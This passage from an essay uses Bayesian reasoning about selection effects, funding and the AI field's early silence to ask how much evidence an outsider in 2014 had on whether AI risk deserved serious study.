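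Suppose 1,000 people start on a ten-step argument, and at each step a fifth of those remaining happen to find that step unconvincing and leave. About 134 hear the last step and 107 accept it. Believers can then say that 80 per cent of those who heard the whole case agree with them, although 89 per cent of the people who started don't. They can also say that four-fifths of the people who considered any particular sceptic's objection rejected it.

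Funding may strengthen this selection. *Democratising Risk* criticises the study of existential risk for relying on a cluster of minority views, including that technology should transform human nature and that the far future matters more than most present concerns. Much of the field is based in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its wealthy donors often hold advisory positions, and this outlook seems to appeal to them. People who doubt the outlook are less likely to apply for jobs in the field, and perhaps less likely to get them.

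This is a good reason to discount advocates' confidence. It is also a reason to be careful about the finding that the AI experts least worried about catastrophe tend to know least about the arguments, since Trammell's process would produce that pattern even if the arguments were bad. But selection among advocates doesn't make the discipline's silence more informative, because it doesn't show whether everyone else examined the question. For an outsider, both the advocates' confidence and the discipline's silence are weak evidence.

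One reader of the post, Raemon, took AI risk more seriously after reading critics' replies over about four years, because the critics didn't seem to understand or address the main points. That inference is fair if the critics were capable and had tried hard. Noosphere89 answers that selection effects are so strong, and so hard to remove, that the arguments themselves can provide only limited evidence. This goes too far, since a reader can check many steps of an argument regardless of who else accepted them, but it is a sound warning about long, loose arguments in which every step merely sounds plausible.

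Another objection is that most neglected speculations deserve their neglect. If only one in 100 deserves study, a discipline's silence lowers the probability that a particular one does to about 0.3 per cent where there are no institutional barriers to studying it, and to about 0.9 per cent where the barriers are strong. Strong barriers nearly triple the probability, but the question is still very unlikely to deserve study. So somebody who knows nothing about an odd claim except that academics ignore it should normally ignore it too.

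The reply is that the starting probability should reflect what is known about the particular claim, so readers who have found a clear mechanism and plausible premises should start with a higher probability than they would for a random speculation. If the figure of one in 100 comes from the record of ideas that disciplines ignored, it already accounts for their silence, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio would count that silence twice. And, as Price argues, a question can deserve study even if the worrying answer is improbable.

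Famous cases such as continental drift bear only on how often disciplines neglect good ideas, and hindsight makes them a biased sample even of those. They leave out good ideas that theorists worked out quickly, such as quantum error correction, which makes neglect look more common than it is. They also leave out good ideas that no one ever pursued, which makes it look rarer. To estimate how often disciplines neglect good questions, someone would have to list promising questions at one date, before anyone knew the outcome, and follow all of them.

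### AI risk as it looked in 2014

Hindsight is a particular problem with AI risk, because progress since 2014 makes early concern look wiser than it may have been. A fairer test uses what an outsider could have known early that year, before *Superintelligence* came out, when AI departments had produced almost no work on the subject. The table shows the probability that the subject deserved serious study, given that silence, for different starting probabilities and views of the discipline. The middle column assumes that the chance of silence was 0.7 if the subject deserved serious study and 0.96 if it did not.

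| Probability before considering silence | Few barriers (0.3 and 0.95) | Some barriers (0.7 and 0.96) | Strong barriers (0.85 and 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 7% | 15% | 18% |
| 50% | 24% | 42% | 46% |

The column for few barriers is hard to defend here, because it assumes a 70 per cent chance that AI researchers would have produced a noticeable literature if the subject had deserved one. Failed forecasts had made human-level AI an awkward topic, the argument was little known, and the subject offered few ready-made problems to anyone who wanted to work on it. The last two barriers aren't prejudice, but they weaken the inference just as much, because silence is weaker evidence the fewer people have looked, whatever stopped them. The middle or right-hand column therefore seems closer to the truth, though nobody can choose between them with much confidence.

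An outsider should account for the dissent separately. The AAAI panel gave no detailed reasons for its scepticism and called for more research, so its view is better evidence against alarm than against study. Müller and Bostrom's survey is evidence in the other direction, since the leading AI authors who answered it gave catastrophe, on average, a probability that few people would ignore. If the outsider multiplies the odds by 0.6 for the panel and by 1.5 for the survey, the middle figure of 15 per cent becomes 14. Other people would choose different multipliers, but only a very one-sided reading of either source would change the result much.

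That leaves judging the arguments themselves, as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, tried to do. In GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits that deserved serious discussion, and that "it's a shame that many laugh off such discussion". He also thought the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) sets out his criticisms at length. One was that the institute had neglected the difference between an AI that acts on its own goals and one that serves as a tool by giving people information to act on.

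Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and replied that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, or wrong but not yet answered in clear argumentative writing. He put the point about tools in the second group. An outsider could reasonably count the lack of answers as evidence against the case for AI risk, since its advocates had had more than ten years to write them. It is weaker evidence than it would be in a large field, though, because only a handful of people were available to do the writing.

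Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became a major funder of work on AI risk, and came to share much of the outlook that *Democratising Risk* criticises. He may have been a critic persuaded by good arguments, or an example of the selection that Trammell describes, in which people who stay interested end up believing. It isn't possible to tell which from his career, so a reader would still have to examine the objection about tools.

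How a reader judges the arguments matters more than which plausible view of the silence they take. Suppose a careful reader starts at 20 per cent and thinks the arguments are three times as likely to look this good if the subject deserves study than if it doesn't. The result is 35 per cent with some barriers and 39 per cent with strong ones. If the arguments instead look three times as likely to be this poor if the subject doesn't deserve study, the results are about 6 and 7 per cent. Even a perfect institutional explanation of the silence, with a ratio of exactly 1, would leave the reader at 20 per cent, so any higher figure has to come from the arguments or from other evidence about AI.
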